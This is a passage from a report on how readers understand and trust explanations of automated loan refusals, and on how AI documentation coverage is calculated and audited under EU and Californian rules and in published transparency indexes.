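These are large effects. On the questions that the explanation couldn't answer, the fuller chatbot raised scores by 37 percentage points for attribution charts and 44 for response curves. (Xuan and colleagues also report overall scores. For attribution charts, two of these are four or five points higher than the separate scores imply, so the separate scores are the safer ones to use.)

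With attribution charts, people in the chatbot groups did better on the questions that had an answer, which suggests they had not simply learned to pick "cannot tell". They also got more practice, because they spent six or seven minutes with the chatbot. The experiment had no group whose chatbot left out the limits, so practice could account for part of the gain over the explanation alone. Practice is less likely to explain the gap between the two chatbots, which people used for about the same time.

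A lender can't respond to each reader's question in a refusal letter. The group with only the explanation had a printed note about what it showed, but still answered most of the unanswerable questions. The lender could print a warning about the most likely mistake, such as "This letter does not list every change that would have led to approval". That seems worth trying, but the experiment didn't test it.

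The questions people asked the chatbots are a better guide to what a letter should include. The researchers used a language model to sort the questions, and it classified about 78% as going beyond the explanation on the screen. For attribution charts, the most common such question was what the applicant could change, so readers who learn what counted against them apparently want a counterfactual next.

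Xuan and colleagues also describe earlier work by Xuan with a similar result. People understood what an explanation stated but drew conclusions about things it did not specify, even when the explanation was highly comprehensible. A conventional comprehension test would miss this because it covers only what the explanation states. In the 2026 experiment, the attribution chart would have scored 67.6% on such a test, which might look acceptable for a first draft.

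Asking readers how easy they found the explanation wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Those ratings didn't differ significantly between the three conditions.

### What readers find easy, and what they prefer

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to act as the lender's staff. After eight practice cases, each participant approved or rejected eight loan requests and earned a small bonus for every correct decision. One group worked without AI help, and another saw the AI system's prediction, its confidence and its general accuracy. The other four groups also saw one type of explanation each: similar past cases, a SHAP chart, an if-then rule, or counterfactuals.

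Participants rated the counterfactuals as harder to understand than the SHAP chart. The differences between the counterfactuals and the other two formats were not significant. The researchers asked only whether the explanation "was easy to understand", so they measured satisfaction and did not test comprehension. The format may also have affected the ratings. Participants saw a table of three altered applications with the changed values highlighted, which is much harder to read than a sentence such as "At 25%, we would have approved the loan."

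Although people found counterfactuals harder, they didn't make worse decisions with them. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between formats at the strict threshold the researchers had set, and a follow-up analysis suggested that counterfactuals helped. Counterfactuals also made people more likely to follow the system when it was right. A lender that chose its format by asking staff which was easiest might therefore reject one that worked at least as well as the others.

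Preferences also depend on the decision. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked 698 people to imagine one of six situations and rank six written explanations of it. The situations included a refused loan, a medical diagnosis, a delayed journey and a film recommendation. Overall, people ranked a complete list of causes as the most understandable, sufficient, useful and trustworthy. However, those who imagined the refused loan preferred a counterfactual and a comparison with a successful applicant, perhaps because a refused applicant wants to know how to get the other result.

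The comments people wrote suggest that a lender that picks the wording readers like best could end up with reasons that are plausible but unfaithful. In 135 responses, people judged an explanation partly by whether it mentioned a factor they already considered important or irrelevant. For loans, they often named income and employment, and one wrote, "Income matters". Our applicant's income contributed least to the gap between her and the average applicant, so a letter that gave her income as the reason might please readers more than an accurate one.

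### Trust without understanding

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some learned how the AI worked, some learned how it had reached its recommendation in their case, and the rest got no explanation. This account comes from a November 2026 ResponseSource press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*.

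On a seven-point scale, people's confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and their emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 if they had read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 if they had read how it reached the recommendation.

The release gives no comprehension scores, so it is unclear whether the participants understood what they read. According to the researchers, explanations increased trust mainly because people felt that the court respected them, and a reader can feel respected by an explanation without understanding it.

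A court might welcome fewer appeals, but the effect on the people involved depends on which appeals disappear. An explanation that helps people contest decisions should discourage appeals against correct rulings and encourage appeals against wrong ones. If it reduces both equally, it has made people more accepting without making them better at spotting mistakes. The published results don't distinguish between the two kinds of appeal.

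*Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (Hunsicker, König and Langer, 2025) reports an experiment with 468 people in which a system's performance was described as either an accuracy rate or an error rate. The wording alone affected how trustworthy people found the system.

Cau and Spano found that people followed their loan system more often when it displayed high confidence. But the researchers had chosen the cases so that the system was right in two of the four high-confidence cases and three of the four low-confidence ones. For a loan officer who is supposed to catch errors, more trust is an improvement only if the system is accurate enough to justify it.

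### Legal experts as readers

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked GDPR experts to judge explanations of a refused loan. They approached about thirty people, received nine usable questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews. The experts took the role of the bank's internal legal adviser. Each expert saw a SHAP chart of the model as a whole and two of three explanations of the individual decision: a SHAP chart, a table of counterfactuals, or a pair of if-then rules.

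Most participants found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete, and the researchers couldn't say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The chart of the whole model did worst because it contained nothing about the customer. Participants were evenly divided over whether the individual SHAP chart would let a customer contest the refusal, and one expert called it "too difficult for me".

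Most of the experts who saw the counterfactuals thought an average consumer would find them unclear, but a small majority thought they would be enough to contest the decision. They also thought that neither the counterfactuals nor the individual SHAP chart would let a customer check whether the decision was lawful and fair. One expert said the counterfactuals seemed "great to make a customer happy", because they showed how to improve, but didn't help to assess discrimination. Another said about the SHAP chart that customers could contest a decision even without understanding the explanation, since they would know where to ask further questions.

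Each expert saw one customer whom the model had correctly classed as high-risk and one whom it had wrongly classed that way. Their answers differed little between the two cases. The researchers had told the experts which classification was correct, which a bank might know years later. A customer would have to work it out, and that would be a much harder test of the explanation.

These are careful opinions from a very small group, and lawyers can only guess what an average consumer would understand. Their opinions are more reliable on what a customer would need to use a legal right.

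Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) heard similar doubts when they interviewed eight specialists in law, compliance and AI about the EU AI Act for *From Regulation to Interaction*. The head of an AI company said that tools like SHAP are too technical for most end-users. Others worried that vague rules would lead companies to produce superficial explanations just to comply. Sovrano and colleagues had ranked SHAP first for explanations to affected people, but they scored explanations on properties such as faithfulness and brevity, and a short, faithful chart can still confuse its reader.

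### Plain text, charts and technical wording

Several of the experts in State and colleagues' study asked for text instead of charts. One thought plain text would probably be easier for an average consumer to understand than the SHAP chart, and another said they personally understood text better than plots. This is a reasonable hunch, but the experiments described above don't measure it.

To measure the effect of plain language, researchers would have to give the same reasons to one group as a chart, to another in plain words and perhaps to a third in technical terms. Cau and Spano compared a chart with tables, but these differed in content as well as format. Ahn and Alikhani compared only written explanations, which also differed in content. Xuan and colleagues used graphics throughout and varied the help people received.

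A language model did write part of that help. In Xuan and colleagues' system, ordinary software calculated the attributions and curves, and the language model put the answers into everyday words, using a prepared list of what each method can and can't show. People learned a good deal from the system. But no group read the same information in a person's wording or in technical language, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the information.

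### When explanations cost accuracy

Most people say they want an explanation when no trade-off is mentioned. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with a total of 2,475 participants, who had positive attitudes towards AI that people can interpret. They considered interpretability more important when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, but they put accuracy first.

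Two British citizens' juries looked at the choice in more depth. In a citizens' jury, members of the public hear expert witnesses and deliberate for several days before they vote. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on juries of 18 people each, which met for five days in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. The jurors chose between three imaginary systems for each of four uses:

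| System | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney matching | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation, less accurate than a human expert | 0 votes | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| No explanation, more accurate than an expert | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons were consistent with these differences. They thought a kidney patient mainly needed to know that there was a match, and one compared it to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know what order the balls came up in. In recruitment, they thought that accuracy mattered less because there was no single best candidate, and that rejected applicants could use feedback to improve. In criminal justice, they worried about biased data and thought an explanation might help an offender change.

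A loan decision seems most like a recruitment decision, since the applicant may apply again and can change some of the figures. The juries didn't consider loans, but Hunsicker and colleagues included finance when they asked people to choose a system on behalf of the organisation that would use it. Participants favoured accuracy more strongly in medicine than in finance, hiring or law. Their choice did not depend on whether they might have to justify the decision.

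In the juries, a "partial explanation" meant knowing which variables were important but not how. This is similar to the American notice that cites "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. Twenty of the 36 jurors thought a partial explanation was the best compromise for recruitment, but they were weighing it against a loss of accuracy that an organisation might not face in practice.

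Some jurors valued explanations even though they voted for a medical system that gave none. Thirteen of the 36 said it was at least fairly important for an individual to receive an explanation about kidney matching, and most of those thirteen must still have voted for the system without one. In another survey that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but nobody asked them to give up any accuracy for it.

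The design may have led the jurors to favour accuracy in medicine. The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, while the witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice were people who would use the systems. Kennedy cites a caution from the Information Commissioner's Office, which helped fund the two juries, that the organisers may have led jurors to trust the systems by stressing their accuracy without mentioning their limits. The recruitment result was also less stable than it looks from the total, because 14 of the Coventry jurors chose the middle option while the Manchester jurors split evenly between all three.

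Separate juries run by the RSA, a British charity, didn't focus on this trade-off but raised some of the same concerns. Participants worried about a lack of explainability in recruitment and wanted human oversight of AI in policing. In healthcare, they were more concerned that AI would lack empathy.

van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a right to explanation in every case may not match what citizens want, and that rules should differ by field. The votes support different rules for how much explanation to give by default. They are weaker grounds for denying one to a person who asks, since a patient whose diagnosis was wrong may need an explanation that most other patients would happily do without.

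### A reader test for a draft notice

An organisation can borrow enough from these studies to test its own letters. Suppose the lender has drafted this one:

> We have refused your loan application. We used three figures:
>
> - your income: 40,000 a year
> - your debt repayments: 40% of your income
> - your missed payments: 1
>
> Compared with our average applicant, your debt repayments and your missed payment lowered your score the most. If your debt repayments had been 25% of your income, and nothing else had been different, we would have approved the loan.
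>
> If any of these figures is wrong, you can call the number below. We will correct the figure and look at your application again.

The lender should recruit people like its applicants, including some who have been refused credit, and give each of them the letter and a one-page summary of invented finances to treat as their own. For a random half, one figure in the letter should contradict the summary. For example, the summary might list no missed payments when the letter cites some, or an income of 52,000 when the letter gives a different amount. The tester should first ask what the reader would do, because other questions could draw attention to the error.

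| Question | Good answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| What, if anything, would you do now? Please show me. | Finds the wrong figure, if there is one, and starts a correction | Ability to act |
| Which figures did the lender use? | Income, debt repayments and missed payments | Comprehension |
| Which two lowered your score the most? | Debt repayments and the missed payment | Comprehension |
| Would debt repayments of 25% have been enough, with nothing else changed? | Yes | Comprehension |
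| Would an extra 6,000 of income have been enough? | The letter doesn't say | Comprehension |
| If you reduce your debt repayments to 25% and apply again next year, will you get the loan? | The letter doesn't say | Comprehension |
| How easy was the letter to read? | No right answer | Satisfaction |
| How reliable do you think the decision was? | No right answer | Trust |

Every comprehension question needs "the letter doesn't say" as an option, as Xuan and colleagues recommend for studies of explanations generally. The lender should also score questions that can be answered from the letter separately from those that can't. Otherwise, a reader who ticks "the letter doesn't say" every time would get some credit without understanding anything.

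The useful measure of readers' ability to act is how many more of them start a correction when their letter contains a wrong figure than when its figures are correct. If 40 of 50 readers with a wrong figure do so and only 5 of 50 with correct figures do, the letter helps people find errors. If 20 of 50 do in each group, it just prompts complaints. A letter that readers rate highly for trust, but in which few notice the wrong figure, is the worst result for applicants, though it might look like a success in a customer survey.

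The test can start with a few readers. Xuan and colleagues stopped at nine interviews because later interviewees were making much the same mistakes as earlier ones. Comparing two versions of a letter would probably take more readers, since Xuan and colleagues calculated that they needed about 53 people per condition to detect a medium-sized effect. With 50 readers, a score of 80% could be off by about 11 points in either direction. None of the studies establishes a pass mark, so the lender has to choose one, preferably before it sees the results.

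If many readers think an extra 6,000 of income would have been enough, the lender could add that the letter doesn't cover other changes. The chatbot experiment suggests it would be better to also give the answer, for example that an income of 52,000 would have led to approval. The lender could then test both versions on new readers. The same method would show whether a chart helps or gets in the way, provided both versions contain the same facts.

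### Paid volunteers and imaginary refusals

The people in the online experiments probably read more carefully than the average recipient of a refusal letter, and lenders also have to write for the kinds of people these studies excluded. Two teams, Xuan and colleagues and Cau and Spano, recruited paid research participants through the website Prolific, accepted only people whose earlier work had high approval rates, and excluded anyone who failed their attention checks. Ahn and Alikhani dropped 141 of their 839 respondents, including people who had left questions unanswered.

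Some groups are also scarce on such websites. Participants in Cau and Spano's experiment were 32 on average and needed a high level of English. Ahn and Alikhani recruited separately for people aged 55 and over, but only 62 of their final 698 participants were 65 or older. Xuan and colleagues required participants to use a desktop computer, while many applicants will read a refusal on a phone.

The effect of a real refusal is harder to predict. A real applicant has more reason to read closely, and she knows her own finances. If the lender claims she missed a payment, she can tell at once whether that is true, whereas a participant reading about Alex cannot. But she may also be upset and stop reading before the paragraph about corrections.

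A lender could compare two accurate versions of its real notices by sending each recipient one at random and counting how many ask for a correction, how many of those corrections are justified, and how many recipients are approved when they apply again.

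## How documentation coverage is calculated for each release

A lender with a refusal letter that readers can use still needs system documentation, and each new version of the scorecard can make some of it wrong. *Documentation coverage* is the share of the required documentation that a release actually has:

Coverage = number of required items documented ÷ number of items required

A weighted version lets some items count for more than others and gives partial credit:

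Weighted coverage = sum of (weight × score) ÷ sum of weights

Each score runs from 0 for a missing item to 1 for a complete one. If all the weights are equal and every score is either 0 or 1, the two formulas give the same result. Deciding which items to require and what counts as documenting one is harder than calculating the coverage.

### One release with ten required items

Suppose the lender puts version 3 of its scorecard into use and requires ten items of system documentation:

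| Required item | Exists | Describes version 3 | Passes a reader test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, and which loans it covers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Version number, and changes since version 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights and cut-off | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| When staff should override a result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How staff should interpret a score | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data behind the weights | Yes | No | No |
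| Overall error rate | Yes | No | No |
| Error rate by age group | No | No | No |
| Known risks | No | No | No |
| Plan for monitoring after launch | No | No | No |
| **Coverage** | **70%** | **50%** | **40%** |

The reader test works like the one for the refusal letter, except that the readers are the staff or auditors who will use the document. An outdated document fails automatically, because even a reader who understood it would learn the wrong scorecard's error rate.

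All three percentages are correct, and the lender can use them together to see what work remains. It has to write three documents, update two and reword one. A manager who saw only the 70% would know about the three missing documents but not about the updates or the rewording.

The lender could also report that 80% of its up-to-date documents passed the reader test, since four out of five did. This figure is twice the 40% only because it leaves out the five items that nobody wrote or updated.

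Coverage changes when documents are also scored for depth. If four of the seven existing documents are detailed and three contain only a sentence or two, and a brief document earns half a point, coverage is (4 + 1.5) ÷ 10 = 55%. Weighting can also change the figure. If each of the three missing items counts three times as much as each of the others, coverage based on existence alone falls from 70% to 7 ÷ 16, or 44%.

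The easiest way to raise the coverage figure is to shorten the list of required items. If the lender decides that a three-line scorecard doesn't need the three missing items, its coverage becomes seven out of seven, or 100%, with no new documentation. There may be good reasons to drop an item, but the lender should record those reasons and report how many items it dropped.

Coverage also depends on who may read the documents. Suppose a lender has seven of the ten documents on its list, and auditors can see all seven, loan officers four and the public two. Measured against all ten, coverage is 70% for auditors, 40% for loan officers and 20% for the public. But the lender doesn't owe the public all ten, so each group needs its own list. If the lender owes the public three documents, including the two it can see, public coverage is 67%.

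### Twelve releases, nine of them documented

Suppose the lender has released twelve versions of the scorecard, and nine of them had documentation on the day they launched. The share of releases with documentation at launch is then 75%. This is close to the 70% for version 3, but that figure measures how much of a single release's documentation exists.

Coverage of releases and coverage of required items can't replace each other. If each of the lender's nine documented releases had seven of the ten required items and the other three releases had none, the lender would have documented 75% of its releases but only 63 of 120 items, or 53%. If a release counted as documented only when it had all ten items, the lender's coverage of releases would be zero.

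Every release also counts equally toward the 75%. If the three undocumented releases were in use for a long time, they might have scored 60,000 of the lender's 100,000 applicants. Documented releases would then have scored only 40% of applicants. An applicant or a regulator would probably care more about that number.

Coverage also depends on the date for which it is calculated. Documents that the lender wrote a month after launch would raise today's figure but not the figure at launch. A release that was documented at launch can also have outdated documents today, for instance if the lender has since started using it for a different kind of loan.

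### What counts as a release

The lender can't count its releases until it decides which changes create a new one. The AI Act has a narrow test for this, called *substantial modification*. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, a change to a system already in use is substantial if it meets two conditions. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial *conformity assessment*, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, and the change affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A high-risk system changed in this way counts as new and needs a new assessment, according to the European Commission's *Recital 128*. Changes to a system that keeps learning in use don't count as substantial if the provider planned and assessed them in advance.

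CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, shows how hard this test is to apply. Its example is a retailer that buys a system for ranking job applicants. If the retailer starts using the system to decide on promotions and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos, it has probably made a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if:

- the retailer retrains the system on the past year's applications, which could slightly change how well it works for different groups
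- the retailer adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides
- the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one

Whether a version counts as legally new depends partly on what the provider planned for at the start. CERRE points out that providers therefore have a strategic choice about how broadly to define the first assessment, and this choice also affects coverage. If only two of a lender's twelve versions count as legally new, and both have documents, its coverage is 100%, even though three of the twelve have none.

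A lender would do better to use a stricter definition for its own count: a new release begins whenever the same application could get a different score or decision, or when the system is used for a new purpose or to assess a new group of people. Raising the cut-off from 24 to 26 would count, because an applicant with 25 points would now be refused even though no weight has changed. Correcting a typo on the loan officer's screen would not count. If a system learns continuously, the lender could save a copy every month and count each copy as a release. The lender could then mark which releases the law treats as substantial.

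This produces many releases, but they don't necessarily require much new writing. CERRE cites the European Commission's guide to product rules, under which a provider doesn't have to produce new documents for aspects that a modification doesn't affect. An old document can therefore count as current for a new release if someone has checked that it still applies and recorded the check.

A document can become outdated even if the system it describes hasn't changed. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to warn staff when a patient gets worse afterwards. The warning system uses the risk estimate to set its alarm thresholds, so if the provider recalibrates the risk system, the warning system may perform worse than documented. Organisations that connect systems in this way need to recheck the documents of every system that uses the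 changed output.

### When the law requires new or updated documents

Three sets of rules show how much the legal triggers differ:

| Rule | When the provider needs new documents | When it has to update them | Who gets them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act Article 11, high-risk systems | Before the system goes on the market or into use | Continuously | Authorities and assessment bodies |
| AI Act Article 53, general-purpose models | For each model it places on the market | Continuously | Authorities on request; companies that build on the model; the public for a summary of the training content |
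| California's SB 53, frontier models | By the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model | With each substantially modified version | The public |

The European Commission's *Article 11* requires providers to keep their documentation up to date but sets no deadline in days, so an auditor who wants to score how current the documentation is has to choose one. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. Article 11 will apply to Annex III uses, such as credit scoring, from December 2027, along with the other postponed high-risk rules.

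The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of the documentation. Several items concern releases, including the system's version, its relation to earlier versions, and the relevant changes the provider has made over the system's lifetime. The annex also requires documentation of the measures that help deployers interpret the system's outputs, so a coverage calculation based on it has to include explanations.

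Annex IV contains no formula for coverage, so the result depends on whether one counts its headings or the individual entries under them. It has nine headings. Two of them, the general description of the system and the account of how the provider built it, have eight lettered points each, and counting those points separately gives 23 entries. A provider that had documented everything except those two headings would have covered 78% of the headings (seven of nine) but only 30% of the entries (seven of 23). An auditor also has to judge which entries a given system needs, because the annex requires them only "as applicable".

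Providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have had separate duties since August 2025. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires one set of documents for authorities and another for companies that build the model into their own systems. Open-source models are exempt from both unless they pose systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XI* reproduces the required contents, which include the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture and licence.

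The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a large pre-training run and everything the same provider later develops from it as one model. Twelve versions from one run would therefore need one set of documents, kept up to date, and coverage counted by model would be either 0% or 100%. The guidelines aren't binding, but they set out how the Commission will enforce the AI Act. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself only in exceptional cases. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold for the computing power used in the modification at one third of that used to train the original.

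California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers only frontier models, which it defines as general models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law. Each transparency report must contain seven items, such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add four more:

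- a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators took part
- the other steps taken under their published safety framework

A large developer that published only the seven basic items would cover 7 of 11, or 64%, without documenting anything about risk. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, made a roughly similar accusation in September 2026, alleging that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments the company had committed to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

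SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Only large developers have to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a model meets that description. Two large developers could make similar changes to their models and only one publish a report, yet both could truthfully claim to have documented every release that met their own criteria. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws.

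California also has a broader rule that requires developers of generative AI systems to post documentation about their training data whenever they release a new or substantially modified system to the public (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). None of these rules would apply to the lender's scorecard, because it is neither a frontier model nor generative.

### The AI Transparency Atlas

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, turned the weighted formula into an automated audit. They divided documentation into eight sections, with weights that add up to 100:

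| Section | Weight |
|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25 |
| Critical risk | 20 |
| Model details | 15 |
| Training data | 15 |
| Intended use | 10 |
| Inputs and outputs | 6 |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5 |
| Risk mitigations | 4 |

Each section has one or more weighted subsections. Deception, for example, is worth 4 of the 25 points for safety evaluation.

For each subsection, the software searches the web for model cards, technical reports, blog posts and similar sources. Three language models then read the results and independently label the documentation "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority label stands. Mamirov and colleagues scored 50 models this way for less than $3 in total, so a regulator could afford to repeat the scoring every week.

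xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, while most providers were below 60%. Across all the models, documentation of deception lost the most points, 148. Since that subsection is worth 4 points and there were 50 models, the most they could have lost is 200, which means they earned only about a quarter of the available credit. For hallucinations, where a model makes things up, they lost 124 of 200 points, and for child safety 116.

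These scores are hard to check. The paper doesn't specify how many points a "mentioned" label is worth. A model with detailed documentation for half the total weight, brief mentions for 40% and nothing for the rest would score 50% if a mention gets no points and 70% if it gets half the points. The paper also has no rule for cases where the three language models choose three different labels.

The number of subsections is also inconsistent. The text repeatedly gives it as 23, but the scoring table lists 36. The table is probably correct, because the weights of its 36 subsections add up to exactly 100, but it is unclear how many separate judgements the software made.

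A majority vote helps only if the language models make different mistakes. If each one is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of the three will be right about 90% of the time. But all three read the same search results. If the search misses the document that contains a piece of information, all three will wrongly label that information "absent", and the vote will not correct the error. Mamirov and colleagues ran the software on many types of model but report no comparison with human ratings, the obvious way to measure how often this happens.

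For anyone interested in explanations, the biggest problem with the score is that it leaves out interpretability. Before building the scoring system, Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, but over 80% had nothing on interpretability. The paper calls interpretability critical for governance, yet none of the 36 rows in its scoring table covers it. A provider could therefore score 100% without documenting how anyone can understand the model's outputs, even though Annex IV, which the scoring system uses as a baseline, requires this information.

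Interpretability would be simple to add as a new row worth 5 points. A model that now scores 80 out of 100 and has no documentation on interpretability would then get 80 ÷ 105, or 76%. The drop is small, but it would give the provider a reason to document interpretability, which currently earns no points.

A computer can't just look for the right headings, because the model cards had 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use the model. A program that searched only for "Intended use" would have marked many existing sections as missing.

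Mamirov and colleagues observe that developers rarely update documentation after major changes to a model, but the researchers' score hardly measures this. The version number, release date and version history are together worth 3.5 points out of 100, and the audit covered only one point in time. The researchers plan to track documents across releases later. The score also covers only public documents, so a provider with a complete confidential file for regulators could still score poorly.

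A lender shouldn't copy these weights for its scorecard. Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and child safety count for 18 points, which makes sense for a chatbot, but fairness and bias count for only 3.

### Transparency standards

None of the main international standards appears to define a coverage percentage for explanations. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including the documents it keeps. ISO/IEC 12792 provides a common vocabulary for the kinds of information that make an AI system transparent. IEEE 7001 comes closest to a measure, because it defines levels of transparency for different groups, such as users and accident investigators. But each level describes how much a system reveals to one group, so it can't show what share of an organisation's releases have up-to-date documents.

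Mamirov and colleagues conclude that no authoritative standard specifies what AI documentation must contain, how detailed it should be or how to structure it. Existing standards can still help a lender draw up its list of required items. For instance, the National Law Review recommends ISO/IEC 42001 to companies preparing for SB 53.

The European Commission could fill part of the gap, because Article 53 lets it specify measurement methods that make documents on general-purpose models comparable and verifiable. However, the article particularly mentions the entries on computing resources and energy use, which are much easier to measure than explanations. For now, a company that advertises "95% documentation coverage" uses its own definition, and the number means little unless the company publishes the list of items, the definition of a release and the scoring rule.

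### Targets that reward empty documents

Suppose the lender's board sets a target of 90% coverage and counts any document that exists. The version 3 team is at 70%. It could spend weeks measuring error rates by age group, or create three pages that each read "To be confirmed" and report 100% the same afternoon. This can happen without dishonesty, because people under time pressure tend to do the work that gets counted.

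Scoring depth makes it harder for providers to write for the score, and Mamirov and colleagues rely on it for that reason, but it can reward length instead. A language model may well rate a ten-page discussion of fairness as "detailed" even if it never gives an error rate. It would be better to define the minimum content of each item in advance. For error rates by age group, this could be the rate for each group, the number of people tested, the test date and the scorecard version. A page without those facts would score zero, regardless of its length.

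Some checks are easy enough to run on every release. Software can compare the version number in each document with the version in use, which would catch many outdated files. Annex IV already requires providers to have the responsible people date and sign test reports. Someone other than the author should do the scoring. The lender should fix the list of required items before work on the release starts, so that nobody can drop a difficult item just before the deadline.

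None of this shows that a document is true. A well-written, up-to-date document can still give the wrong error rate, and a reader test won't reveal it. An auditor has to repeat some, but not all, of the tests. If two of the seven existing documents contain false results and the auditor rechecks three at random, the auditor has a 71% chance of finding at least one of the false ones. California's law depends on a similar division of work. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes it as trusting companies to disclose evidence about their models while government bodies verify their claims.

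A single percentage also lets less important documents make up for a missing important one. Version 3 could reach 90% and still have no error rate by age group, which might be the only document that would reveal discrimination against older applicants. The lender could prevent this by requiring a few specific documents before any release, whatever its overall coverage.

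## What audits of published documentation have found

Researchers have audited the documents published by AI companies, British government departments and New York employers. These audits cover system documentation and public notices, not explanations of individual decisions. Unlike a lender, which can calculate documentation coverage from its own files, outsiders have to work from what an organisation publishes, and they often don't know how many documents should exist.

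### 32,000 model cards

In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites their finding that only 44.2% of the models had a card. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often.

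The 44.2% figure makes documentation look scarcer than it was for most users, because each model counts equally, whether it is a student's experiment or has millions of downloads. Most of the heavily downloaded models had a card. The study is also several years old and covers only models that developers chose to share on Hugging Face.

### Thirteen companies and a hundred indicators

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the large companies that make foundation models, the large models that EU law calls general-purpose, on 100 indicators worth one point each. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have run the index since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the third and most recent edition.

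The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write a report on their flagship model. The researchers wrote reports for six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, from public sources. Two researchers then independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could correct or add to their reports after seeing their first scores, which raised the scores by 9.7 points on average.

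The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies were fairly open about the rules for using their models and secretive about how they built them:

- All 13 published terms of use and a log of changes.
- Twelve published tests of what their model can do, but only four tested its risks before release and published the results with it.
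- Six did not disclose how they number and retire versions, so a customer may struggle to tell which version it is using.
- None disclosed how far the training data overlapped with the test questions, which can make a model look better than it is.

A company can earn a point without publishing the information. If it rents its computers and doesn't know how much energy they used, for example, it can earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that does know. That seems fair to the company, but the reader still doesn't get the energy figure.

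The index also covers only one model per company, so it can't show what share of a company's releases have documentation. None of its 100 indicators covers explanations to people affected by a decision, so IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean that a bank using IBM's model could explain why it refused a loan.

### How much of the fall was real

The average score was 17 points lower than the 2024 average of 58, but the two are hard to compare because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers adapted 36 from earlier ones and wrote 55 new ones. They also made some stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for describing several of its model's capabilities in broad terms, but now it has to list those it specifically trained the model to have. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* takes these changes into account when it reports the fall, although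 its title states the decline without qualification.

The companies changed too. Five developers scored in 2024 were not scored in 2025, and they had averaged about 63. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. Recalculating the averages for the same companies in both years gives a much smaller fall:

| Companies included | 2024 average | 2025 average |
|---|---|---|
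| All companies scored that year (14, then 13) | 58 | 41 |
| The nine scored in both years | about 55 | 49 |
| The seven that wrote their own report in both years | about 56 | 54 |

The last row matters because companies that write their own reports can reveal information nobody could have found by searching. In 2025 these companies averaged 54, while companies whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. Some of that gap probably exists because secretive companies are less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30%. The drop is worrying, though the researchers also contacted a different set of companies.

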